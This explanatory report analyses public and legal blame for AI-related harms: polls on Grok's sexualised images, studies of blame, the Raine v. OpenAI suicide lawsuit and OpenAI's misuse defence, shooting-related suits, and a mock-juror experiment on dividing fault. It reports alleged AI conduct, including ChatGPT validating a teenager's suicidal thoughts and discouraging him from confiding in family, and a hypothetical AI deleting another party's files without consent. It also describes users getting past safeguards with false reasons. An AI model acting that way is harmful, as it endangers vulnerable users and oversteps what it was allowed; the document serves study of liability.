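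All these questions are about what companies or their tools should be permitted to do, not about who is to blame once a user has made an image. Someone who thinks a tool should not be permitted to make such images may still put the whole blame on the user who makes one.

The polls have a more limited bearing on blame, since they relate only to whether xAI had a duty to prevent the harm. Almost everyone in these samples thought AI tools should not produce such pictures. People who hold that view would probably also think xAI had a duty to stop Grok from producing them. They could still disagree about how much xAI could have done and how its fault compares with the user's.

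The British survey also found that 13% of respondents had a favourable view of Musk and 73% an unfavourable one, about the same as in September. Opinions of X had barely changed since the previous January. People may have blamed the users instead, or those who blamed Musk may already have disliked him. The figures fit either explanation, but they show that a company can break a norm that nearly everyone accepts without measurably harming its reputation, at least when that reputation was already poor.

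### Who people blame when nobody tricks the AI

YouGov has asked directly about blame in a different setting, surveying over 18,000 consumers in 17 markets about chatbots that give customers wrong information, such as an airline's bot that promised a passenger an unavailable discount. Asked who should be most to blame, 54% chose the company using the chatbot, 26% the developer and 3% the customers. Another 3% said nobody was to blame.

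These customers had done nothing wrong, so we can't infer from the 3% figure how people would judge someone who asked Grok to undress a stranger. The more useful result is that respondents blamed the deployer more often than the developer, with 80% choosing one or the other. That distinction hardly matters to the public in Grok's case, because xAI made the chatbot and owned the platform.

Respondents also gave companies little extra leeway for deploying an AI. In a separate question, 71% said companies should generally be responsible for wrong information from their chatbots, compared with 76% for mistakes by customer service staff and 79% for errors on their websites. The chatbot figure ranged from 57% in France to 81% in Britain.

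*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) examined how people judge the user instead. In the study, 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore read about Robin, who quickly skims a blog post and then publishes it. Some read that Robin had written the post with a standard language model such as ChatGPT, others that Robin had used a personalised model trained on earlier writings, and others that Robin had used no AI. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

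Robin is careless rather than malicious. The story most resembles the case of an honest user who fails to check what the AI produced, and it contains no manipulation or open instruction to do harm. The table gives the change in Robin's average rating compared with using no AI. Singapore is missing because a programming error spoiled the comparison there.

| Country | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model |
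|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +11.4 | +13.2 | −18.5 | −4.2 |
| United States | +5.5 | +2.7 | −24.7 | −7.2 |
| China | −3.1 | +2.2 | −11.8 | −6.7 |

Using a standard model greatly reduced the credit Robin received for a helpful post in all three countries. It did not significantly reduce blame for a harmful post in any of them, and in the United Kingdom it increased blame. The type of model also made little difference to blame. Only Chinese participants blamed Robin more for using the personalised model than the standard one, by about five points. That difference was no longer statistically significant once Earp and colleagues controlled for participants' experience with AI and attitudes to technology.

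Earp and colleagues attribute the pattern to different standards for credit and blame. People earn credit through effort and skill, which the AI supplied, but carelessness is enough for blame. One American participant wrote that if you publish something under your own name, "it's your responsibility". A person who asks Grok for a sexualised picture of a stranger wants the result, so they have a weaker excuse than Robin, and saying "the AI made it" is unlikely to reduce their blame much.

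Participants rated only Robin, though, so the study cannot show whether blaming the user led them to blame the company behind the model less. Kneer and Christen, by contrast, analysed answers from 307 participants who rated both the pilot who bombed surrendering soldiers and the commander, who had neither ordered the crime nor tricked anyone.

In all three countries, participants held the commander more responsible when the pilot was an AI. This roughly offset the AI pilot's lower rating, so the average rating for the two did not change significantly. Participants seem to have assigned the nearest human the responsibility they were unwilling to assign to the machine, although the rating scales did not require this. The two changes may not have balanced exactly, since in Germany the drop for the pilot was larger, relative to the spread of answers, than the rise for the commander. Even with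 that rise, participants held the commander of an AI pilot less responsible than they held a human pilot.

### Whether blaming prompters takes blame off the company

X and xAI have both emphasised the user's guilt. That helps the company only if blame for one party reduces blame for the other.

When a user gives an open instruction, blaming one party mostly doesn't seem to reduce the blame on the other. Carro and Lagnado's fourth study is the nearest experimental match to the January images, because the user openly orders a crime and the developer has released the system despite knowing what it could do. Participants blamed both heavily, and adding the developer did not lower the user's blame rating.

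This makes sense if people judge the prompter on what he wanted and why, and the company on what it could and should have prevented. A man's wish to humiliate a former girlfriend doesn't show whether xAI tested its image editor. At most, his malice might slightly reduce the blame people put on the company, as Murray and Lombrozo's results suggest.

Manipulation is different because the effort it takes affects the blame on both the user and the company. If a user needed twenty false accounts and a hundred reworded prompts to get an image, he was determined, but the company had also put up real obstacles and may have been less able to stop him. This can increase the user's blame and reduce the company's, unless the company already knew the method.

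Whether people see a case as manipulation or as an open request therefore matters a great deal to xAI. Musk described unwanted images as the result of adversarial hacking, which put them in the category where blaming the user helps the company most. The Harwood case may belong in that category if the allegations are true, but most of the millions of pictures from January do not, because users only had to ask for them.

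The results also depend on how a survey measures blame. YouGov's respondents in 17 markets had to pick the party most to blame, so choosing one meant not choosing another. Converting ratings into shares has a similar effect. People in Carro and Lagnado's study rated the developer's blame at nearly 78 out of 100, but as a share of the total blame, the developer gets 36%, compared with 41% for the user and 23% for the AI.

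A company that cannot persuade people it did nothing wrong may therefore still gain by getting them to ask who is most at fault, because they will usually blame a malicious prompter more than the company. The plaintiff in the class action has the opposite interest, since she can say that her stepfather and xAI were both badly at fault. She has no reason to play down what he did unless it turns out that he needed an elaborate trick to do it.

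## Raine v. OpenAI and the defence of misuse

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. OpenAI answered in November that Adam had misused the product and got round its safeguards. The case differs from the Grok cases, in which users harmed other people, because the user accused of misuse is the one who died.

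Adam Raine's conduct doesn't fit a single category. OpenAI says he got past ChatGPT's warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, which would be manipulation by false context. But both sides also say he told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts, and his parents say much of the harm came from its replies to those honest messages.

### The family's claims and OpenAI's answer

The family's law firm, Edelson PC (2026), says GPT-4o, the model Adam used, made him psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family, and gave him instructions and encouragement. His parents are suing for wrongful death, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive business practices.

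The Raines also allege that OpenAI had "the ability to identify and stop dangerous conversations" and used that technology to block requests for copyrighted material, but not to stop conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The law firm Tyson & Mendes quotes their allegation that OpenAI knew its emotionally engaging features "would endanger minors and other vulnerable users without safety guardrails". Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would test whether OpenAI and Altman rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market.

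In its answer, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management. Futurism quotes OpenAI as blaming the harm, "in whole or in part", on Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI also relied on its terms of use and on Section 230, an American law that generally protects online services from liability for content that others provide.

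| Issue | The family's position | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | ChatGPT deepened Adam's crisis and encouraged him | He had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT |
| Adam's conduct | He used ChatGPT as OpenAI had built it to work | He misused it and broke terms that prohibit its use for suicide or self-harm |
| Safeguards | OpenAI's systems detected the danger, but the company did not end the conversations | ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times |
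| Foreseeability | OpenAI knew the risk to minors | His use was unforeseeable |
| Legal protection | The claims concern OpenAI's own design and warnings | Section 230 bars the claims |

Edelson called the answer disturbing. He said OpenAI was faulting Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

The public has seen only parts of the evidence. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's complaint used "selective portions" of the chats, and that it gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts sealed. The figure of 100 referrals is also selective, since it leaves out how often ChatGPT failed to refer Adam to help and what the chatbot wrote after each referral.

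### What the misuse defence requires

OpenAI's list combines kinds of use that the law treats differently. A use can be unauthorised because it breaks the company's rules, or unintended because the company had another purpose in mind, and still be foreseeable. For example, a chair maker can foresee that people will stand on its chairs, so it cannot escape liability for a collapse just by saying that the chair was meant for sitting.

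Under California's standard jury instruction on misuse, the company has to prove that the misuse happened after the product left its possession and was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. If the company proves this, the misuse counts as the sole cause of the harm. If the misuse was foreseeable, it is not a complete defence, but jurors can still reduce the award by assigning some of the fault to the victim. OpenAI's phrase "in whole or in part" allows for both outcomes.

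The terms of use therefore do little to support OpenAI's misuse defence. They may show that Adam broke a rule, but a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm is also evidence that OpenAI had considered the possibility. ChatGPT's repeated referrals to crisis resources are evidence that OpenAI took precautions, which helps it against the negligence claim. But they also weaken the misuse defence, because ChatGPT could not have kept making them unless OpenAI had expected some users to be suicidal and trained it to respond to them.

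OpenAI could reply, much as Microsoft did over Tay, that it foresaw the general danger but not this particular way round its safeguards. It is hard to decide how specific the company's foresight has to be. Nearly every lie is unforeseeable if the company must have predicted the user's exact story, but almost every lie is foreseeable if it only has to know that people give false reasons.

Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about dangerous behaviour (Fortune, 2025). It typically warned them, but answered once they falsely claimed an innocent purpose. The centre published the test in August 2025, after Adam's death, so it cannot show what OpenAI knew that April. But it does suggest that getting past the warnings took no special skill, which makes it harder to call such conduct extraordinary.

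The family also alleges that OpenAI had instructed ChatGPT to assume that users had the best intentions. There are good reasons for such an instruction, since nurses, novelists and worried parents all ask honest questions about suicide. But if OpenAI chose to have ChatGPT accept users' explanations, it should have expected that some of them would be false.

OpenAI's points about Adam's earlier risk factors are a separate argument about cause, and would matter just as much if he had never broken a rule or given a false reason. They could persuade a jury that he might have died anyway, but California's test for causation is whether a party's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so an earlier cause does not rule out a later one.

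Even a successful misuse argument may cover only part of the case. A false reason for asking might explain why ChatGPT gave Adam information it would otherwise have withheld, but not why it discouraged him from talking to his family, as his parents allege, because he did not need to trick it into doing that.

### Whether Section 230 applies

If Section 230 applied, it would protect OpenAI whether or not Adam misused ChatGPT. But it doesn't fit the case well, because it covers content that someone else provides, and OpenAI's own model wrote the replies. OpenAI could point out that the replies depended on what Adam typed, although a user's prompt usually contributes much less to a reply than a social media user contributes to a post.

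Courts have also limited Section 230's protection for social media companies. In litigation over harm to young users, a California judge held that the law does not apply unless plaintiffs try to hold a company liable for allowing other people's content to exist, according to Mekelburg's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*. The companies still had to answer claims about how they designed and ran their platforms. The Raines also make claims about design, so they can use the same reasoning, though the ruling did not concern chatbots.

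A claim about defective design also raises the question of whether a chatbot is a product. George Mason University (2026) reports that a court accepted that it might be, in an earlier case over the death of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI, a companion chatbot. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, courts ask whether particular features resemble things that product law already covers, such as warnings, default settings and safeguards. Foreseeable misuse is part of the same inquiry, so a court that treats ChatGPT's safeguards as product features will probably also ask which attempts to get round them OpenAI should have expected.

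### Age, distress and long conversations

Adam's age makes his conduct easier to foresee. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes lawsuits in which state attorneys general object that OpenAI had classified its app as suitable for users from the age of 12 or 13. A company that admits teenagers has to expect that some will lie about why they want something. A jury is also likely to assign less fault to a young user, because American courts generally compare a minor's conduct with that of a reasonable child of the same age.

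Adam Raine's distress weakens the comparison with an ordinary manipulator. The man who lied to a chatbot to get into his former partner's email account wanted to hurt somebody and needed the chatbot's help. People in a suicidal crisis often hide it from everyone, so a false reason may be a symptom of the crisis rather than a plan to get around a product's safeguards. Under the Path Model, Raine's lie was intentional, but his distress is a mitigating reason for it.

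The misuse defence is also odd when used against the person a safeguard was meant to protect. Filters against bank hacking are meant to stop users from harming others, but safeguards against suicide are meant to protect the user, sometimes from his own wishes, so his attempts to get past them are part of the danger they should address. Similarly, a company that sells medicine with child-resistant caps can't defend a cap that opens too easily by arguing that the child was not supposed to open it.

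Long conversations give the company more evidence about the user. A single question with a harmless explanation is ambiguous, so a chatbot that answers it may have made a reasonable mistake. The same explanation is much less believable after the user has talked about suicide for months. The family alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages and that the company did nothing. If that is true, OpenAI may have had warning of the danger even if Adam's false reasons fooled ChatGPT in the moment.

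Long conversations are also technically harder to handle. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. That offers an innocent explanation of the failure, but testing could have revealed the weakness, so it matters a great deal when OpenAI learned of it. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that the company had developed new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Later improvements like these don't prove that the earlier testing was negligent, and courts often refuse to admit them as evidence of negligence.

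### Control after release

Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) argue on philosophical grounds for holding AI companies responsible in such cases. They compare chatbots with novels and video games, which can also move people who know the content isn't real. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of more suicides among young men. A novelist fixes the text, and readers cannot change it. Game developers set the rules and can change them after release, although players find ways round them.

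AI companies have less control over content than game developers do, because each user's messages shape what the chatbot writes. But the companies choose its initial personality, put some topics off limits, watch how people use it and can update it at any time. Voinea and colleagues conclude that companies are morally responsible for "broadly foreseeable harms" from their chatbots, even though they can't control every reply.

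Their argument concerns moral responsibility, but it also exposes a weakness in the legal defence. California's jury instruction is about misuse after a product has left the maker's possession. ChatGPT arguably never leaves OpenAI's possession, since it runs as an online service and every message passes through OpenAI's systems. Unlike a ladder maker, who usually learns about misuse from an accident report, OpenAI can sometimes learn about it while it is happening.

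It can also exclude a particular user. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, fearing that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it was told of the situation. Edelson PC, which also represents her, alleges that OpenAI's safety system had flagged the man earlier and that a human reviewer had restored his account.

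A company's ability to intervene doesn't settle how much it should intervene. More than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week in early 2026. According to OpenAI's figures from autumn 2025, about 1.2 million users a week showed signs of suicidal thoughts or plans. Staff cannot read all those conversations, automated systems make mistakes, and some users would stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought a company was watching. Ending a conversation could also leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to.

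These objections are strong when a user makes one worrying remark, but weaker when the company's own system has repeatedly flagged the same teenager. A company also has milder options than reading everything or cutting him off, such as having a trained person review the account. The word "broadly" is more open to dispute, because using it assumes that general foresight is enough.

### The Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge shootings

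OpenAI has also argued that it could not have foreseen harm to third parties. A woman is suing the company in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University in April 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

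This defence can apply even when the user doesn't trick the system, since he can ask questions that seem ordinary and never mention what he intends to do. If the gunman did that, OpenAI has a better argument than in Raine, where the user had disclosed the danger himself. If he made his intentions plain, the case is closer to an open instruction, and the company will find it much harder to say that it could not have known.

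OpenAI could win on the separate issue of the duty to warn even if its systems had detected signs of danger, because American law doesn't usually require anyone to warn strangers about another person's crime unless the parties have a special relationship. In October the widow told the court that the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

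The lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 concern the opposite situation, in which the company allegedly did know. Edelson PC, which represents the families, alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the shooter's account eight months earlier for planning gun violence. The firm says a safety team then urged the company's leaders to tell the police, but they only deactivated the account, and the shooter opened another. OpenAI has acknowledged it did not alert the police, and Altman has apologised.

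If the allegations are true, OpenAI can hardly call the shooter's use of ChatGPT unforeseeable. It would have to argue instead that it had no duty to do more, or that telling the police would not have prevented the attack. Monitoring can help a company prevent harm, but it also creates a legal risk, because each warning the company records and ignores becomes evidence of what it knew.

### The litigation up to December 2026

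On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge grouped Raine with eleven other lawsuits against OpenAI (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026) and paused all twelve until they had a common trial judge. During the pause, nobody could file motions about the exchange of evidence or challenge the legal basis of the claims. OpenAI supported the grouping, while the Raines and the plaintiff in one other case opposed it. The Raines had sued first, so they had the most to lose from waiting for the others.

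A related federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT that allegedly reinforced his delusions. His estate is suing over his suicide, while his mother's estate is suing in state court over the killing. In April a federal judge refused to pause the federal case because of "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would resolve all its issues (Daily Journal, 2026). Soelberg is not accused of tricking ChatGPT, and if his estate's account is right, he believed what he told it.

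The court in Raine does not appear to have ruled publicly on the misuse defence or announced a trial date. Around the start of December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) said the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation, announced further lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

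On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight coordinated their lawsuits and share lawyers. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents, while its products helped cause violence, suicide and delusions. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

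The misuse defence is less useful against a claim of deception. In Raine, OpenAI can argue that the harm resulted from what one user did. The attorneys general can reply that parents relied on a promise of safety, whether or not their child tried to get past a safeguard. They also complain that some safeguards are easy to circumvent, so evidence that a teenager circumvented one could support their case. OpenAI could still argue that it never promised its safeguards were impossible to defeat, and the outcome will depend partly on what it told parents.

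OpenAI also takes a risk by calling a use unforeseeable, because the plaintiffs will then want to see what it had foreseen. Chambers notes that companies in such cases can face extensive demands for records of design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments long before a trial, even if they eventually win. Records of careful tests that did not reveal the weakness would be OpenAI's best evidence, but the defence would probably fail if the records showed that OpenAI knew of the weakness and did nothing about it.

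### Reactions to the defence

Press reaction to OpenAI's answer was hostile. Futurism called it "a shocking argument", and a writer at PC Gamer found it unbelievable that the company would base any part of its defence on a breach of its terms of use. Edelson, who represents the family, criticised it at least as harshly. These reactions don't measure public opinion, because journalists pick out what they find outrageous and Edelson was arguing for his clients.

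Voinea and colleagues quote the journalist Kevin Roose, who wrote about the earlier Character.AI case that some people saw attempts to blame AI companies as a moral panic or "a lawyer-led cash grab". Both that view and the hostile articles could exist with almost any split in public opinion.

The experiments on blame don't settle the matter either, because Carro and Lagnado's stories and YouGov's survey didn't involve a vulnerable minor accused of getting round safeguards. If Alicke is right, sympathy for Adam and anger at the company would make people judge OpenAI more harshly. But the defence also draws attention to what Adam could have done differently, which may make people blame him more, as it did with the victims in the research on rape.

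## Mock jurors dividing fault when the AI cannot be sued

If Raine goes to trial, the jury may have to divide fault in percentages, and ChatGPT cannot have a share because it is not a legal person. Jurors who think the chatbot itself did wrong will have to put that blame on someone else or drop it. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published an experiment on this choice. They had 199 Americans act as mock jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI, and recorded what happened to the AI's share of the fault once participants could no longer blame it.

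The users in these cases are careless or unlucky. None of them tricks the AI or openly asks it to do harm, so the results are only indirect evidence about manipulation.

### Four stories of accidental harm

In every story, a company called Z Inc. has built and deployed an AI system named GenAIZ. The victim loses $100,000 and sues both the company and the user.

In the fake kidnapping story, a fan makes fake recordings of an influencer crying that she has been kidnapped. He makes one with GenAIZ and the others with older voice-cloning software, then shares them on a fan forum, against the forum's rules. A scammer plays one to the influencer's husband, who sends money without phoning her. The fan is the least sympathetic of the four users, but he knew nothing about the scam. The scammer is the one who acts maliciously, but participants could not assign him any fault.

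In the weight-loss story, a man asks GenAIZ for a diet plan for a friend. He passes it on with its warning that people with kidney conditions should see a doctor first, and adds his own advice to fast for 24 hours every week. The friend, who has never mentioned his kidney condition, ignores the warning and ends up in hospital. His doctor testifies that the diet was safe, and medical tests show that the fasting caused the damage.

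A novelist emails his manuscript to friends as an ordinary file, although his publisher had suggested view-only links. One friend, an editor, uploads it to GenAIZ to get feedback he can pass off as his own. Z Inc. trains GenAIZ on uploads unless users opt out, and strangers later extract long excerpts and post them online. The publisher cancels the book deal.

In the data loss story, a restaurant owner and a neighbouring electronics seller share a web server. The restaurant owner gives GenAIZ the password and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning that the server also holds the seller's records. GenAIZ finds the server full and deletes older files without asking. The seller, who managed the server, had ignored two emails recommending backups.

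Nguyen and colleagues wrote the first two stories so that the company did not contribute to the harm, and the last two so that it did. Before dividing the fault, participants answered yes-or-no questions based on the Path Model, each with a sentence that indicated the answer. For example, they read that Z Inc. could easily have made GenAIZ ask for consent before deleting files. These sentences reduce disagreement about the facts, but in a real lawsuit the two sides often dispute the company's role.

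### Three rounds of dividing fault

Participants first learned a simplified legal definition of fault. An act counted as fault only if a reasonably careful person would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and that sort of harm was foreseeable. For example, a surgeon who infects a patient by operating with unwashed hands meets all three conditions.

Each participant judged two of the four stories, which produced 398 records. In the first round, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. In the second, the researchers told them that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and they divided the fault among the other three. Before the third round, they learned how the law turns fault into compensation. They then divided the fault again while an on-screen calculator showed how much each defendant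 might owe.

Nguyen and colleagues registered their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data, so they could not choose a hypothesis afterwards to fit the results.

### Who blamed the AI

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one of them. The rate was 39.6% for the leaked manuscript, 37.1% for the data loss, 15.6% for the fake kidnapping and 9.5% for the weight-loss plan.

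The low rates are unsurprising because GenAIZ's diet was safe and the police could not tell whether the scammer had used its recording. In the other two stories, GenAIZ gave out the manuscript in one and deleted the files in the other. Since the company also contributed only in those two stories, the experiment cannot show whether people were reacting to the AI's conduct or to the company's.

Even the higher rates are modest compared with Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking studies, in which an AI that only obeyed its user received an average blame rating of about 47 out of 100. The mock jurors were judging accidents rather than a crime, they had a legal definition to apply, and any fault they assigned to the AI reduced someone else's share.

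Participants who blamed the AI disagreed about its relationship to the company. One gave GenAIZ 65% of the fault for the data loss because it deleted important data "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame Z Inc. separately. Another gave GenAIZ 35% but added that it could delete files only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to". The first view benefits the company, at least until jurors learn that they can't blame the AI.

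Joo found that people who saw more mind in an AI gave it more responsibility. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link. The correlation with the AI's share of fault was .12 for perceived agency and .11 for perceived experience, and either could have arisen by chance. But Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems that participants used in their own lives, not about GenAIZ. Two-thirds of participants also rated those systems at zero for both pain and pleasure, which left little variation in perceived experience to correlate with fault. The result doesn't rule out that people blame a particular AI more when it seems more human.

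### Where the AI's share went

Blame leakage is the part of the AI's share of the blame that moves to the user or the victim instead of the deployer. Measuring it requires deciding where that share should have gone, and Nguyen and colleagues measure it under two different views.

The first view is that the deployer should take all of the AI's share of the fault. As one participant said, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." Employment law is similar in that an employer is generally liable for all of an employee's share. In a Pennsylvania case that the researchers cite, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court held the employer liable for the combined 64%.

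On the second view, everyone's share should grow in proportion to its original size. When American law reassigns the share of a party that cannot pay, it divides that share in proportion to fault much more often than equally. In a California case, the solvent defendants had shares of 10% and 40%, and the court raised them to 20% and 80%.

Each view gives a formula. Let V, D, U and A stand for the shares of the victim, deployer, user and AI, with a 1 for the first round and a 2 for the second:

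Absolute leakage = (V₂ − V₁) + (U₂ − U₁)

Proportional leakage = 100 × D₁ ÷ (100 − A₁) − D₂

Absolute leakage is the total number of points that the victim and user gain. Proportional leakage is how far the deployer's share falls below what it would have been if all three parties' shares had grown in proportion.

In the first round, three participants divided the fault for the leaked manuscript identically: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then handled the AI's 15 points very differently.

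| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | 0 | −7.9 |
| 99 | 12% | 47% | 41% | 8 | about 0 |
| 33 | 25% | 30% | 45% | 25 | 17.1 |

Participant 167 gave all 15 points to the deployer. Participant 99, who wrote that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility", kept the proportions the same. Although there was now more fault to distribute, Participant 33 cut the deployer's share by ten points and more than doubled the victim's.

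Across the study, mock jurors assigned the AI some fault in 97 records. Nguyen and colleagues found absolute leakage in 71 of them (73%). Blame leaked to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. For proportional leakage, they left out two records in which jurors had put all the fault on the AI, because these had no proportions to preserve. They found proportional leakage in 26 of the remaining 95 (27%), with blame going to the user alone in 13, to the victim alone in 10 and to both in three. They also ignored very small shifts.

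The 73% figure depends heavily on the view that the deployer should absorb the AI's entire share of the fault. In 45 of the 71 records, leakage occurred only by that standard. A participant who scales up everyone's share has not favoured the company, but the victim still loses money if the law would otherwise have charged the AI's share to the company.

The 27% figure is better evidence that some people shift blame to the user or victim when they can't blame the machine. But 26 records are only about 7% of the 389 that passed the attention check.

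Some of those people may simply have changed their minds. No comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still available, so we don't know how much the shares would have moved anyway. Real jurors also never give the AI a share and then take it back. A juror who sees only three names on a verdict form may not think of blaming the AI.

### What the victim can collect

Leakage affects the victim through two sets of legal rules, which differ from state to state.

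One set of rules deals with the victim's own fault. Under comparative negligence, the court subtracts the victim's share from the award, so a victim who is 10% at fault for a $100,000 loss can recover $90,000. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault at all recovers nothing. Only four states and the District of Columbia still have that rule, according to a chart by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer (2018), last updated in June 2026. Many other states use comparative negligence but award nothing if the victim's share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state.

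The other set of rules determines how much each defendant owes. Under proportionate liability, each pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any one defendant at fault, however small its share. The law firm Kennedys, in *The consequences of being even 1% liable*, warns that many defendants in American accident cases are surprised to learn this.

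*Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* explains that a victim cannot recover more than the total harm. A defendant that has paid more than its share can usually try to recover the excess from the others, but it will recover little if they have no money.

The American Law Institute's restatement of this area of law, for which Powers and Green were the reporters, sets out five systems, some of them compromises. Under one compromise, a defendant is jointly and severally liable only if its share of fault reaches a threshold, such as 51%.

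The next table shows how these rules apply to the three participants' second-round answers if the user has no money and the deployer can pay.

| Rules | Participant 167 (victim 10%, deployer 55%) | Participant 99 (victim 12%, deployer 47%) | Participant 33 (victim 25%, deployer 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence, proportionate liability | $55,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability from 51% | $90,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
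| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $90,000 | $88,000 | $75,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under proportionate liability, the novelist gets $25,000 less with Participant 33's division of fault than with Participant 167's, even though the two participants began with the same opinion of everyone involved. Joint and several liability narrows the difference to $15,000, which comes from the fault shifted to the novelist himself. Under the threshold version, even Participant 99's mild adjustment costs the novelist a lot, because it leaves the deployer just below 51%.

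When jurors shift fault to the user, the victim loses money only if the user cannot pay his share. The case for changing the law therefore depends on how often users are too poor to pay, which the experiment did not measure.

### Whether jurors bend their findings

If victims recover nothing once they are 50% at fault, a sympathetic juror may be tempted to assign the victim 49% of the fault and save about half the award. Nguyen and colleagues tested for this in the third round, when about two-thirds of participants learned a rule with such a threshold and the rest learned only comparative negligence and proportionate liability.

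Learning about a threshold made participants 3.9 percentage points more likely to end up on the side that favoured the victim (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. Only 10 of 258 records crossed the threshold, nine of which favoured the victim, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group.

Almost none of the participants who crossed the threshold admitted to thinking about the money. One lowered the victim's share in the data loss story from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to recover damages, and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the company's share in the manuscript story from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that Z Inc. had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, a detail that isn't in the story.

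Real juries seem to adjust their division of fault to affect compensation more often than mock juries do. *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes* (Best and Donohue, 2012) compared 823 jury verdicts from 2001 and 2005 in American negligence suits unrelated to AI. Juries put more than half the fault on the plaintiff in 21.9% of cases in states where such plaintiffs could still receive compensation, but in only 7.6% in states where they could not.

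Part of that gap probably comes from cases that never reached a jury, because people who expect most of the blame have little reason to sue if they will recover nothing. If that were the whole explanation, the remaining verdicts would have kept their proportions, and about 14% of them would have put between 40% and 49% of the fault on the plaintiff. The actual figure was 19.5%, so juries probably also lowered some plaintiffs' share of the fault enough for them to recover damages.

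The mock jurors had less reason than real jurors to change their percentages because of the cut-off. They had already assigned percentages twice, and the survey reminded them of their earlier answers, whereas most juries in states with a cut-off can learn about it before they decide on a percentage. The mock jurors also hadn't sat in a courtroom with an injured person, and they couldn't adjust the award, which the researchers fixed at $100,000. Best and Donohue cite an earlier experiment in which mock jurors who knew about the cut-off assigned the plaintiff less fault but also tended to award less money.

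The test of joint and several liability was especially weak. Participants could have protected the victim against a user who could not pay by giving the company 1% of the fault, but only two of the 68 records under that rule moved the company up from zero. However, nobody had told participants that the user was short of money. The calculator showed the most the victim could recover if both defendants could pay, and giving the company 1% would not have changed that total. Participants could see the company's maximum bill rise sharply, but they had to guess why that might matter.

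In older research cited by Nguyen and colleagues, the legal scholar Valerie Hans found little support for the popular idea that jurors blame companies simply because the companies have money. The jurors she studied held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, but they were also suspicious of people who claimed to have been injured.

### How closely the participants resembled a jury

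Nguyen and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific and accepted only people with at least a bachelor's degree who had completed between 100 and 1,000 studies there. Everyone had to pass an arithmetic question and a reading test, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up. Those who remained were probably better than most jurors at keeping the legal definition of fault in mind. If less practised jurors rely more on their moral reactions, they may blame the AI more often.

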